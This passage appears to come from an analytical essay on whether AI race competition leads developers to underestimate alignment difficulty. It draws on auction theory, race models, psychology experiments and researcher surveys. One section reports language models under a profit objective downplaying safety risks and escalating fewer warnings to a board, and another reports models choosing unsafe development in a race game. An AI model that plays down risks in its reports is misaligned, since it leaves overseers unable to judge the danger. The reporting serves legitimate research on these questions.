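Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions. Bidders for an oil field each estimate how much oil it holds, and the bidder with the highest estimate wins but has probably overestimated. A sensible bidder allows for this by asking what the field is worth if everyone else thinks it is worth less, and bids lower. A developer could likewise ask how dangerous a release must be if its rivals have all looked at it and held back. Suppose the true danger is as likely to be above 20 percent as below it, and varies about as much as the errors do. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four companies should then go ahead only if its estimate is below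 10 percent. If the true danger is 30 percent, this rule lowers the chance that any of them goes ahead from 50 to 9 percent.

So the curse isn't inevitable, as the forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* stresses, but people seem to be bad at correcting for it. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reexamines a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman in which a buyer bids for a company that is worth one and a half times as much to the buyer as to the seller. Only the seller knows the company's value to them, which could be anything from 1.50 to 6.00, and they accept any bid at least that high. A buyer who overlooks that acceptance signals a lower value will bid 3.56 and expect to make about 2.06 if the seller accepts. But a seller who accepts 3.56 values the company at no more than that, so the buyer makes only about 0.23 on average. The best bid is 3.00, but buyers in the experiment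 bid even more than 3.56.

Buyers apparently didn't consider what the seller's acceptance implied. Greed doesn't explain their mistake, because in a version where the naive bid was too low, buyers bid even lower. An AI company could make the same mistake without wishful thinking.

Acting alone isn't always a mistake, as *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues. Bostrom and colleagues themselves discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most of his peers presumably thought he shouldn't, but they suspect that people remember such successes better than the failures. Past successes are also a weak argument for a gamble that could end in human extinction.

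A more serious difficulty in applying the curse to AI is that nobody is holding back. A company could tell that it was the outlier if its rivals were holding back, but several companies are already building powerful AI. Optimism then matters mostly because it affects how many precautions each company takes.

### An optimist against a realist

In the basic race model with μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams take precautions of 0.5 if they judge the danger correctly and 0.25 if both think it is four fifths of its true size (θ = 0.8). Now suppose one team is an optimist and the other a realist. This example extends the model by Armstrong and colleagues and isn't one of their results. It assumes each team can predict how careful the other will be.

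Let a be the optimist's precautions and b the realist's. As long as b is at least as large as a, the realist wins with probability (1 − b + a)²/2, and a win is worth b to it. Its expected payoff is highest when

b = (1 + a)/3.

The realist therefore cuts its precautions whenever the optimist does. The optimist would cut to 0.40 against a rival at 0.5. The realist cuts in reply, which gives the optimist a reason to cut further, and the optimist settles at about 0.38 and the realist at about 0.46. The table also shows a more extreme optimist, who thinks the danger is half its true size.

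| Optimist's θ | Optimist's precautions | Realist's precautions | Optimist wins | Chance of disaster | Optimist's true payoff | Realist's true payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no optimist) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 58% | 59% | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 75% | 87% | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The milder optimist expects a payoff of 0.29 and gets 0.22, but still does better than the realist, who judged everything correctly. The extreme optimist wins three out of four races against the realist, but its AI hardly ever works, so it ends up worse off than the realist. Someone who looked only at the winners of many such races would see mostly optimists, although half of the teams that entered were realists.

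An optimist's confidence doesn't scare a realist out of an AI race, because a realist who backs down still suffers the disaster if the optimist's AI fails. With e = 1, the realist also gains nothing if that AI works. In *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, by contrast, a cautious contestant who backs down at least avoids the harm of a fight.

Friendlier teams are safer from this, but not immune. If e is 0.5, two realists take full precautions and there is no risk. Replacing one of them with an optimist whose θ is 0.8 lowers the optimist's precautions to 0.89 and the realist's to 0.93, which raises the chance of disaster from zero to 9 percent. The realist's best reply is now (1 + 2a)/3, so the realist responds twice as strongly to the optimist's cuts as before. It would have been fairly content to see a careful rival win, but it has much more reason to stop a careless one.

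### Who founds, funds, joins and leaves

Bostrom and colleagues suggest a majority vote as one remedy, since the average of several honest estimates is better than the lowest. In the example with five companies, the chance that a majority would estimate the danger at less than 20 percent is only 3 percent. But they see a problem with giving a vote only to those who can act. Some people could have acquired the means to act but didn't, because they decided long ago that the project was a bad idea. A vote among the leading AI companies would leave out everyone who declined to start one for that reason.

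The same thing can happen among employees. Suppose that of 1,000 researchers, half put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent and half at 50 percent, for an average of 30 percent. If 20 percent of the less worried group and 5 percent of the more worried group join AI companies, the average estimate among the companies' researchers is 18 percent. If 10 percent of the less worried recruits and 40 percent of the more worried ones later quit, the average falls to about 16 percent. This happens even though nobody changes their mind and the companies hire anyone who wants to join.

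There is experimental evidence that competitions attract people who overestimate their chances. In Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo's *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), players chose whether to enter a market in which the top-ranked entrants shared $50 and the rest each lost $10. Chance decided the ranking in some rounds, and skill at puzzles or trivia decided it in others. More players entered when skill decided, and entry was most excessive in groups who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. Many entrants expected to make a profit even though they expected entrants as a whole to lose money. The volunteers seem to have forgotten that the other players had also volunteered because they thought they were good, a mistake Camerer and Lovallo call "reference group neglect".

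Later experiments limit what one can infer from this. Moore and colleagues found in 2007 that too many people entered markets that looked easy and too few entered markets that looked hard, as Collins recounts in *Overconfidence*. Building the world's most advanced AI looks very hard. Grieco and Hogarth explain excess entry without overconfidence, arguing that people like to take uncertain bets in areas where they feel competent. A machine learning researcher might join a risky AI project for that reason while judging the risk correctly. All these experiments concern people's chances of beating others. They make it plausible that AI companies attract people who overrate their chances of winning, but provide no direct evidence about alignment.

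Funding could select for optimism too. A founder who thinks alignment will take six months can promise investors a product sooner than one who thinks it will take three years. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find that supporting the second founder can backfire for a funder who cares about safety. In their model, two developers divide their computing power between performance and safety. One correctly judges how much computing power safety takes, and the other underestimates it. A funder can halve the price of computing power for either developer.

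Funding the realist is better if the optimist is optimistic enough and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. But if the two disagree only moderately, funding the optimist can be safer. Jensen and colleagues find a similar result when developers disagree about how bad a disaster would be, and they explain it by how the careless developer reacts. It cuts corners to keep up with a better-funded rival, but can put more into safety when it has the lead. They found these patterns by solving the model on a computer for many sets of inputs, so there may be exceptions. A very large subsidy to either developer makes the race safe, because the other can no longer compete. A philanthropist with a modest budget who backs the slightly more careful of two companies may therefore do harm.

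Departures may matter as much as hiring. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, whom Bostrom and colleagues discuss, helped start Britain's atomic bomb project because he feared a German bomb. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the US would use the weapon. His departure removed a doubter from the project without persuading anyone who stayed. Researchers who resign from AI companies over safety have the same effect on the companies they leave. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) drew attention to one such departure, from Anthropic.

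### Founders who were worried

The history of the leading AI companies doesn't fit this story very well, because several of them were started by people who feared AI. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity. The companies' leaders also don't talk like people who got their jobs by thinking the problem was easy. Fudenberg and Koh recall that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei said "I would prefer that."

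Fear could itself bring people into the race. Founders who think their own AI would be safer than a rival's have an extra reason to compete, which David Tan calls the "saviour premium". In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan connects this to the unilateralist's curse, because each of these founders acts on her own judgment that she is the right person to build AI, and together they speed up the race.

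In this case, founders are selected for a high opinion of their own carefulness. Suppose ten worried people consider starting an AI company, and each estimates, with some random error, how much safer she would be than the others. Most of those who go ahead will have erred in their own favor. Reference group neglect would make this worse. A founder may compare herself with the careless company she imagines would win if she stayed out, when her actual rivals include other people who founded companies because they thought they would be the careful ones.

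Founders who worry about alignment could still underestimate its difficulty. The "safest hands" argument appeals mostly to people who think alignment requires special care and that such care will be enough, so worried founders are likely to come from that group. If alignment is much harder than they think, they will be too optimistic as a group, even though they are much more worried than the average person.

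Selection can also change as a company grows. Nolan reports that Anthropic, now a public company worth about $1 trillion, is losing allies that helped make it. Fear of AI may have attracted its first employees, but people now have many other reasons to want a job there.

### How to tell selection from motivated reasoning

A survey that finds AI company employees more optimistic than outsiders can't show why. In the example with 1,000 researchers, those who joined had an average estimate of 18 percent on their first day. If they had arrived with an average of 30 percent and talked themselves down to 18, a survey a year later would give the same result.

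Interviews have a similar problem. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on 25 interviews. Researchers at frontier companies regularly discussed the possibility of AI improving itself, with encouragement from their superiors, while academics were systematically skeptical. The study suggests that closeness to the most advanced systems and opposing cultures may both have shaped these views. People who already took the idea seriously may also have been more likely to join the companies. This disagreement is about AI's future capabilities, but one about alignment would be just as hard to interpret.

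The obvious solution is to ask the same people more than once. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) did this with 89 people at a Harvard event about AI risk. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 percent before the event to 56.9 percent after it. Since the same people answered both times, a change in who was answering can't explain the rise. But selection may well explain why the average was above 50 percent before the event, as people who go to an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most.

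An equivalent study of AI companies would record applicants' views before they are hired, after a year, and after they leave. Researchers would also need to follow people who turned down offers, because everyone's views change as new evidence about alignment appears. They would again have to ask about the danger at a stated level of precautions. Alexander cites a long record of warnings from AI company leaders, which is a crude version of such a study, but it tracks what they said in public and not how hard they thought alignment was.

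If those who joined became more optimistic than those who declined, selection could not be the whole explanation. Motivated reasoning might have changed their minds, but so might something reassuring they learned inside the company. Comparing colleagues who see the same test results but have different amounts of money at stake could help separate the two. The number of shares they hold is a poor basis for this comparison, because optimists may choose to keep more. A sudden rise in the company's value would be more informative, since it makes early employees much richer than recent recruits who work alongside them. If the early employees then came to think alignment was easier and the recruits didn't, motivated reasoning would be the most likely explanation.

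## What do experiments show about racing and about wishful thinking?

It is hard to tell why staff at an AI company believe what they do, because so many things change at once there. In a laboratory, a researcher can change one thing, such as the size of a prize, and keep the evidence the same. Experimenters have studied how people behave in a race and, separately, how fear and self-interest affect beliefs. Nobody seems to have combined the two, so we still have to infer whether racing makes people underestimate a danger.

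### A race with a known risk

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of strangers played rival companies online. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was about nine rounds. When it ended, the player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Players also earned small amounts each round. They got 1 point each if both played Safe and 2 each if both played Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the Safe player got 0.6.

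Playing Unsafe put the winner at risk of a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A winner in the 60 percent group who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. The loser faced no such risk.

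Working through these rules for a nine-round game gives each player's expected points:

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play Safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Both always play Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| A Safe player whose rival always plays Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

In the 60 and 90 percent groups, both players do much better if both stay Safe. But a player does better by always playing Unsafe if the rival does, and a single Unsafe move can win the whole prize against a rival who always plays Safe. In the 90 percent group, that move carries a 10 percent risk of a setback but raises the player's expected total from 59 to about 99.

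Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful in the 90 percent group than in the 60 percent group, and that players' taste for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would affect how often they played Unsafe. Neither prediction held. In the sample used for the main regressions, 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both groups, and their choices in the gambling task had no detectable effect.

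The 10 percent group came later, and its members played Unsafe 64 percent of the time. That is significantly more than the 60 percent group in a simple comparison, but South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and only 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference in Unsafe play is no longer significant in regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

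After both predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after a rival had done so. They estimated that a player who had just chosen Safe, and who would otherwise be equally likely to choose either option, would choose Unsafe about 65 percent of the time after a rival's Unsafe move. Players may have been retaliating or trying to keep up, but some pairs may also have been more reckless than others throughout. A regression that allows for such differences between pairs gives an effect less than half as large, which is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

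The evidence for an effect of falling behind is weaker, even though the paper's title refers to it. When both players had just played Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the p-value was 0.048 in one version of the analysis and 0.113 in another. Among players who had just played Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those who were ahead more likely to play Unsafe again.

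Players in the experiment knew the risk, because the instructions gave them the formula and their screens showed their current risk in every round. Nobody asked them how dangerous they thought Unsafe development was. The experiment therefore tested whether people take a known risk in a race, not whether racing changes their beliefs about it. Many players did take the risk, which fits the models in which racers cut precautions without misjudging anything.

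The experiment is weaker evidence that competition caused the risk-taking, because it had no comparison group of players without rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han do, though, cite older experiments in which people often took more risk when the contest was closer to winner-take-all. Their own game also differs from an AI race in that a setback hurt only the player who caused it, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone.

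### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, which was close to the human figure of 56 percent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. Individual people varied widely, while most of the models kept to a few narrow patterns.

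People barely reacted to differences in the maximum risk, but some AI models reacted sharply. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe in nearly every decision when the maximum risk was 10 percent and in almost none when it was 90 percent. Pham and colleagues calculate that an evolutionary model of the game, in which players copy strategies that earn more, predicts a similar switch, from 99 percent Unsafe play at the lowest risk to 2 percent at the highest.

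The models' choices also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Changing the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured taste for risk barely correlated with Unsafe play.

Some models may not have followed the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven they compared with people. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Larger models probably do better. Still, choosing a different language model or rewriting a sentence could make a simulated AI race careful or reckless, so these simulations are poor evidence about human developers.

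### People overlook what they fear

The best experimental evidence that people believe what they want to believe concerns threats rather than prizes. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,714 people. In the first, participants saw a striped patch for about a seventh of a second and said whether it tilted left or right. One of the two directions meant a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock a few seconds later. Participants' answers did not affect the shock, and they earned money for being right, so they had good reason to report what they saw.

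Participants identified the patch's direction correctly 72.3 percent of the time when it was harmless and 68.6 percent of the time when it signaled a possible shock. The dangerous direction switched back and forth between left and right, so a general tendency to see one or the other can't explain the gap. The other experiments replaced shocks with losses of money and varied what people had to judge.

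| Experiment | People | What was at stake | What they judged | Gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | An electric shock | The tilt of a striped patch | 4 points |
| 2 | 221 | Losing 10p or £5 | The tilt of a striped patch | 17 points |
| 3 | 426 | Losing £1 | The general tilt of eight patches | 4 points |
| 4 | 407 | Losing £1 | Whether most dots were red or blue | 8 points |
| 5, described as losses | 300 | Losing 50p | The tilt of a striped patch | 14 points |
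| 5, described as gains | 300 | Missing out on 50p | The tilt of a striped patch | −5 points |

People seem to have leaned toward the harmless answer, which raised their accuracy on harmless patterns and lowered it on threatening ones. If fear had simply made them clumsy, they should have been more accurate without any threat than they were on average with one. In two of the experiments, Engelmann and colleagues included rounds in which nobody could lose anything. Accuracy in those rounds fell between the figures for harmless and threatening patterns. It matched their average in one experiment and was only slightly higher in the other.

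The gap grew with ambiguity in all of the first four experiments. With shocks, it was about 2 points for the easiest patches and 8 for the hardest, and only the 8-point gap was statistically significant. Evidence about alignment is ambiguous, so it is more like the hardest patches.

#### Losses and gains

The fifth experiment gave two groups the same chances of ending up with the same money. One group started with £16 and lost 50p whenever the bad pattern appeared. The other started with nothing and gained 50p whenever the good pattern appeared. Wishful thinking was strong in the first group, but the second leaned slightly toward pessimism. Some people in the second group may have been hedging, because a person who correctly predicted "no gain" could still collect the payment for accuracy.

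This may explain why earlier laboratory studies, which mostly used gains, had mixed results. Engelmann and colleagues note that Guy Mayraz found wishful thinking in 2011, but Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez tried to replicate his result in 2022 and found pessimism instead. Alexander Coutts found wishful thinking in one of three tasks, and Kai Barron found none in how people updated their beliefs about winning money.

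If the same holds for AI, fear of what could go wrong may distort racers' beliefs more than the attraction of the prize does. An executive would then be more likely to decide that alignment is easy because she can't bear to think about an AI disaster than because she dreams of winning everything, as is usually claimed.

The fear of a rival's victory could also distort belief, though less directly. Someone who dreads a Chinese victory could take comfort from believing that China is far behind, which has nothing to do with alignment. But if she also thinks that racing is the only way to stop China, she can hope for a good outcome only if alignment is easy, so she has a motive to believe that it is. Whether coming second feels like a loss may depend on where a racer starts. A country used to leading the world would probably see second place as a loss, while a new company might see it only as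 a missed gain.

Openly fearing AI may not protect people from wishful thinking. Engelmann and colleagues found that people who reported more anxiety showed, if anything, more wishful thinking, although the relationship was weak.

#### Higher stakes did not make people more accurate

In theories like those of Bénabou and of Brunnermeier and Parker, people weigh the comfort of a false belief against the harm it does them, so larger penalties for error should make them more realistic. Engelmann and colleagues tested this by raising the payment for a correct answer, from 5p to £10 in two of the experiments. When the payment was higher, people took longer to answer and said they were concentrating harder, but in the first three experiments they were no more accurate and no less biased. In the second experiment, bias on threatening patterns cost participants about 87p on average, or roughly ten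 minutes' pay.

In the fourth experiment, anyone willing to count the dots could find the right answer. A higher payment reduced wishful thinking among people who sometimes counted. Those who always counted were right 88 percent of the time and showed little bias whatever the payment. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that self-deception is almost automatic but limited by how clear the evidence is.

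That is a reason to doubt that the danger of extinction will keep AI developers honest with themselves. High stakes would help only if they led developers to run more tests and those tests gave clear answers.

But the same experiments count against part of the claim about winner-take-all races. Raising the possible loss from 10p to £5 made people more anxious but did not significantly increase their wishful thinking. If the size of the stakes hardly matters, an ordinary commercial rivalry might distort beliefs about alignment as much as a race for world domination.

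There are other reasons to be cautious about applying these results. Participants waited seconds for an outcome they couldn't influence, while AI developers have years and can take precautions. Engelmann and colleagues leave open whether people would be more realistic if they could do something about the threat. If so, the results apply best to racers who think they can't change what happens, such as a company convinced that its rivals will never slow down. Participants also differed consistently, and by a good deal. Most showed some wishful thinking, but others leaned toward the worst case, so a company's beliefs could depend on who runs it.

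### When someone has a stake in the answer

Self-interest can also bias people who aren't afraid of anything. In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues gave pairs of students the same file on a lawsuit over a traffic accident and asked them to negotiate a settlement, with one student representing each side. When students learned which side they were on before reading the file, 28 percent of the pairs failed to agree, compared with 6 percent when they learned it afterwards. Students who already knew their side read the file in their own favor.

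Babcock and Loewenstein conclude from this and related experiments that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively (*Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, 1997). They also found it outside the laboratory, in pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The bias can persist even when it hurts the people who have it. Thompson and Loewenstein had people bargain under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides money, and the bargainers' ideas of a fair deal still favored their own side (*Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, 1992).

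These findings have held up better than the ones on wishful thinking about gains. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment on computers in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, and their results largely matched the original.

Auditors are a closer parallel to the people who test AI models, since their job is to judge a paying client objectively. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman asked people playing auditors to value a company. Their valuations favored whichever party they worked for. So did their private estimates, even though they were paid for accuracy, so they apparently believed their own figures. An AI company's safety staff are in a similar position, because they know whose model they are testing before they see any results.

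This kind of bias may arise partly because people argue better for what they believe. Engelmann and colleagues note evidence that people deceive themselves to be more persuasive. An AI executive who has to persuade investors, recruits and regulators might come to believe her own pitch, even if she had no fear of disaster and little interest in the prize.

The comparison is limited because what counts as a fair settlement is partly a matter of opinion. The stakes also differ, since a student who misreads a lawsuit loses a few dollars, while someone who misreads a safety test could be among the victims. But higher payments did little to improve accuracy in the experiments on fear, so the higher stakes can't be relied on to make much difference.

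### Language models with a profit motive

Companies may also get a biased view of danger from the AI systems they use to assess it. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) describes 3,600 trials in which eight language models reviewed safety documents for a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each document contained a worrying sign and a reassuring comment from someone inside the company. In one, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, and the safety coordinator pointed out that this was still below the level that required telling the board.

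In some trials, each model received only its role, the company's policies and the document. In others, an added paragraph said that its primary objective was to maximize profitability. The paragraph also warned against both raising routine matters and missing serious ones, and it never asked the model to play down a risk. Even so, with the paragraph added, the share of cases in which the models recommended telling the board fell from 74.4 percent to 60.5 percent, and they rated the same problems as less severe. They also gave some ratings of "low" severity, which they hardly ever did without the profit objective.

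The models' written reasoning acknowledged the risk in more than 99 percent of cases. The argument that financial considerations made the risk acceptable appeared in 24 percent of cases without the profit objective and 36 percent with it. The argument that an accident would cost more than an investigation became less common when the profit objective was present.

The effect varied widely between models. Under the profit objective, OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini each became more than 15 percentage points more likely to dismiss a risk. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 barely changed. In a small follow-up, the effect on o4-mini fell from about 20 points to 3 when the model reasoned for longer. All eight models were smaller or older than the best available in 2026, so newer ones may behave differently.

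It seems too strong to call this motivated reasoning of the kind psychologists find in people, as So does. A model has no money at stake, and a severity rating is only what it reports. As So acknowledges, the rating may also have mixed up harm to workers with harm to the business, which is why he relies more on the recommendations to the board. A simpler reading is that the models took the profit objective as a hint about which reports were welcome.

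An equally forceful safety objective had almost no effect, which suggests that the models weren't merely following hints, since that should have made them more cautious. But the company's policies already told the models to report worrying safety trends, so a safety objective may have had little to add.

Whichever reading is right, about 14 fewer documents in every 100 would reach the board under the profit objective, so its members could underestimate the danger without any wishful thinking of their own. In a second set of trials without the warning about raising routine matters, even ordinary instructions like "maximize growth" and "maximize efficiency" each made models nearly 10 points more likely to dismiss a risk. The experiments didn't test an instruction to beat a competitor, but an AI company that told its models to help it win the race, and then used them to review safety tests,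 might well get the same result.

### The missing experiment

An experiment to test the claim directly would have to put people in a race, vary how much the winner gets, and measure what they believe about a danger they can't see clearly. The following design combines two existing methods, the race game and the dots from the fourth experiment by Engelmann and colleagues.

Four players each run a company. They all see the same screen of 100 red and blue dots for two seconds, too briefly to count. The number of red dots is the percentage chance that a project without precautions ends in disaster. Each player privately estimates this number. The players then choose their precautions, which slow them down, and race for a total prize of £40. A disaster in the winning project wipes out everyone's earnings.

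The experimenters randomly assign each group to one of three prize splits, in which the winner gets a quarter of the prize (the same as everyone else), 60 percent, or all of it. If the race distorts belief, players should see fewer red dots when the winner gets a larger share. The question is about a project without precautions, so a player can't answer "low" just because she expects everyone to be careful.

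Several details would matter:

- **When players learn the division.** Half of them should learn how the prize is divided only after giving their estimates, as in the lawsuit experiment. Their answers show how people read the dots when the division can't yet influence them.
- **How players earn money for accuracy.** A player who gets paid for both the race and the estimate could insure herself against disaster by giving a high estimate. Paying for only one of them, chosen at random at the end, removes this temptation.
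- **What players expect to win.** Four equal players can each expect £10 however they divide £40. A bigger share for the winner makes safety more attractive only to those who think they will win, so the experimenters should ask about that too, and vary the total prize separately.
- **Gains or losses.** Some players should start with £10 that they can lose, and others with nothing. On the evidence so far, the distortion should be larger among those with something to lose.

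After collecting the estimates, the experimenters would tell half the players the true number of red dots before the players choose their precautions. Comparing the two halves would show how much of the recklessness comes from mistaken beliefs and how much would happen anyway. To test for insincerity, the experimenters would also have players publicly tell an investor how serious the danger is, and the investor would decide how fast their company can go. In some sessions, people would see the dots and then choose between racing and a fixed payment, which would let optimists select themselves into the race.

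| Explanation | What should happen as the winner's share rises |
|---|---|
| The race distorts belief | Private estimates fall, and players who learn the true number take more precautions than those who don't |
| Players judge correctly and race anyway | Private estimates stay the same, and precautions fall even among players who know the true number |
| Players are insincere | Private estimates stay the same, but public statements become more reassuring |
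| Optimists select themselves | Estimates stay the same when everyone has to race, but those who choose to race have lower ones than those who decline |

The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. If estimates typically vary by about 20 points from person to person, 250 people per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Detecting a 2.5-point difference would take about 1,000 people per group.

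A larger prize might also make people observe more carefully. To test for this, the experiment could let some players pay to look at the dots again, much as a company can pay for more safety tests. If a larger prize led players to look more often and estimate more accurately, that would count against the claim. If they mostly paid for another look when the first was alarming, and stopped as soon as the number seemed low, their behavior would closely resemble how a company could test its models thoroughly and still underestimate the danger.

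## Do the people building AI think alignment is easier than others do?

In the experiment just described, the researchers would know how many dots were red, so they could see who had underestimated the danger. Nobody knows how hard alignment is, so researchers can only infer an underestimate by real AI developers from differences between groups, changes over time or failed predictions.

Suppose company staff put the chance of disaster at 20 percent and equally well-informed outsiders put it at 40 percent. At least one group is wrong, but it may be the outsiders, and if the true figure is 10 percent, both are too pessimistic. The gap would support the claim that racing leads developers to underestimate the difficulty of alignment only if both groups had estimated the danger at the same stated level of precautions, and if the gap was wider at companies with more to win. Falling estimates would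 also support the claim if they fell as people stood to gain more, without any reassuring news to explain the change.

Failed predictions would be the best evidence that AI companies underestimate how hard alignment is, because they can be checked against what happens. Before training a model, a company could write down how likely it thought each of 20 kinds of misbehavior was. If it gave each a 10 percent chance, it would expect about two of them to occur. If eight occurred, that would suggest the company had been too optimistic, unless they all had the same cause. Outsiders would have to make the same predictions, because if they did just as badly, the race would be a poor explanation for the company's optimism. A good record would be only partly reassuring, because predictions about current models can't show how well a company would align a model more capable than its developers.

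AI researchers have a record of misjudging how fast capabilities advance. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report two large surveys held a year apart. The combined forecast for when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Researchers who think powerful AI is far off will also expect more time for safety research, so this mistake can make the future look safer even when nobody is motivated to see it that way.

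### What surveys have found

The 2023 survey reached 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and their median estimate was 5 percent. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the mean was higher, at 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question's wording, 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

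Wording strongly affects the answers in these surveys. Respondents gave machines an even chance of beating people at every task by 2047, but of being able to do every occupation only by 2116, although the two are nearly the same thing. Comparing company staff who answered one questionnaire with outsiders who answered another would therefore be almost useless. The questions may also affect who answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed a doomer's point of view. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, but that check could miss people who declined because of their opinions.

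O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 what one thing worried them most about AI (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only about 3 percent named existential risk, and another 4 percent named alignment and control. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation were the most common answers, at 9 to 11 percent each. These figures don't show that researchers think alignment is easy, because someone could put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still worry most about misinformation, which they see every day.

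O'Donovan and colleagues did find one difference by employer that fits the claim. Researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. But those risks range from fraud to unemployment, and many of the firms aren't racing to build very powerful AI.

A smaller survey asked more relevant questions. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, had 111 AI experts rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average ratings were:

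| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

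People in industry were slightly more likely than academics to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, but less likely to think that one can always turn an AI off or that safety work wastes time. At most about 18 respondents worked in industry, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The large gap was between safety researchers and everyone else, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge.

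Field attributes the skepticism to unfamiliarity, not self-interest. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different aims would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. Of all the experts, 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15 percent thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

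If Field is right, many people underestimate the danger without having any stake in a race. But familiarity with instrumental convergence explains only about 5 percent of the variation in whether people called the risks overstated, and people who are already worried are also more likely to learn the terms. Field also had each participant read a short passage, either a warning about technology or an ordinary news story about AI, and opinions barely changed in either case. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that skeptics would change their minds once they had heard the arguments.

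There is still no good comparison of how hard staff at the leading AI companies and outsiders think alignment is. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) comes closest. It reports anonymous interviews from 2025 with 25 researchers, of whom seven worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, and nine were academics. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and those who expressed little concern were mostly academics. On this question, then, company staff were if anything more worried. But the sample was small and far from random, since 182 people received invitations and many participants came through the interviewers' own contacts.

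### What insiders say

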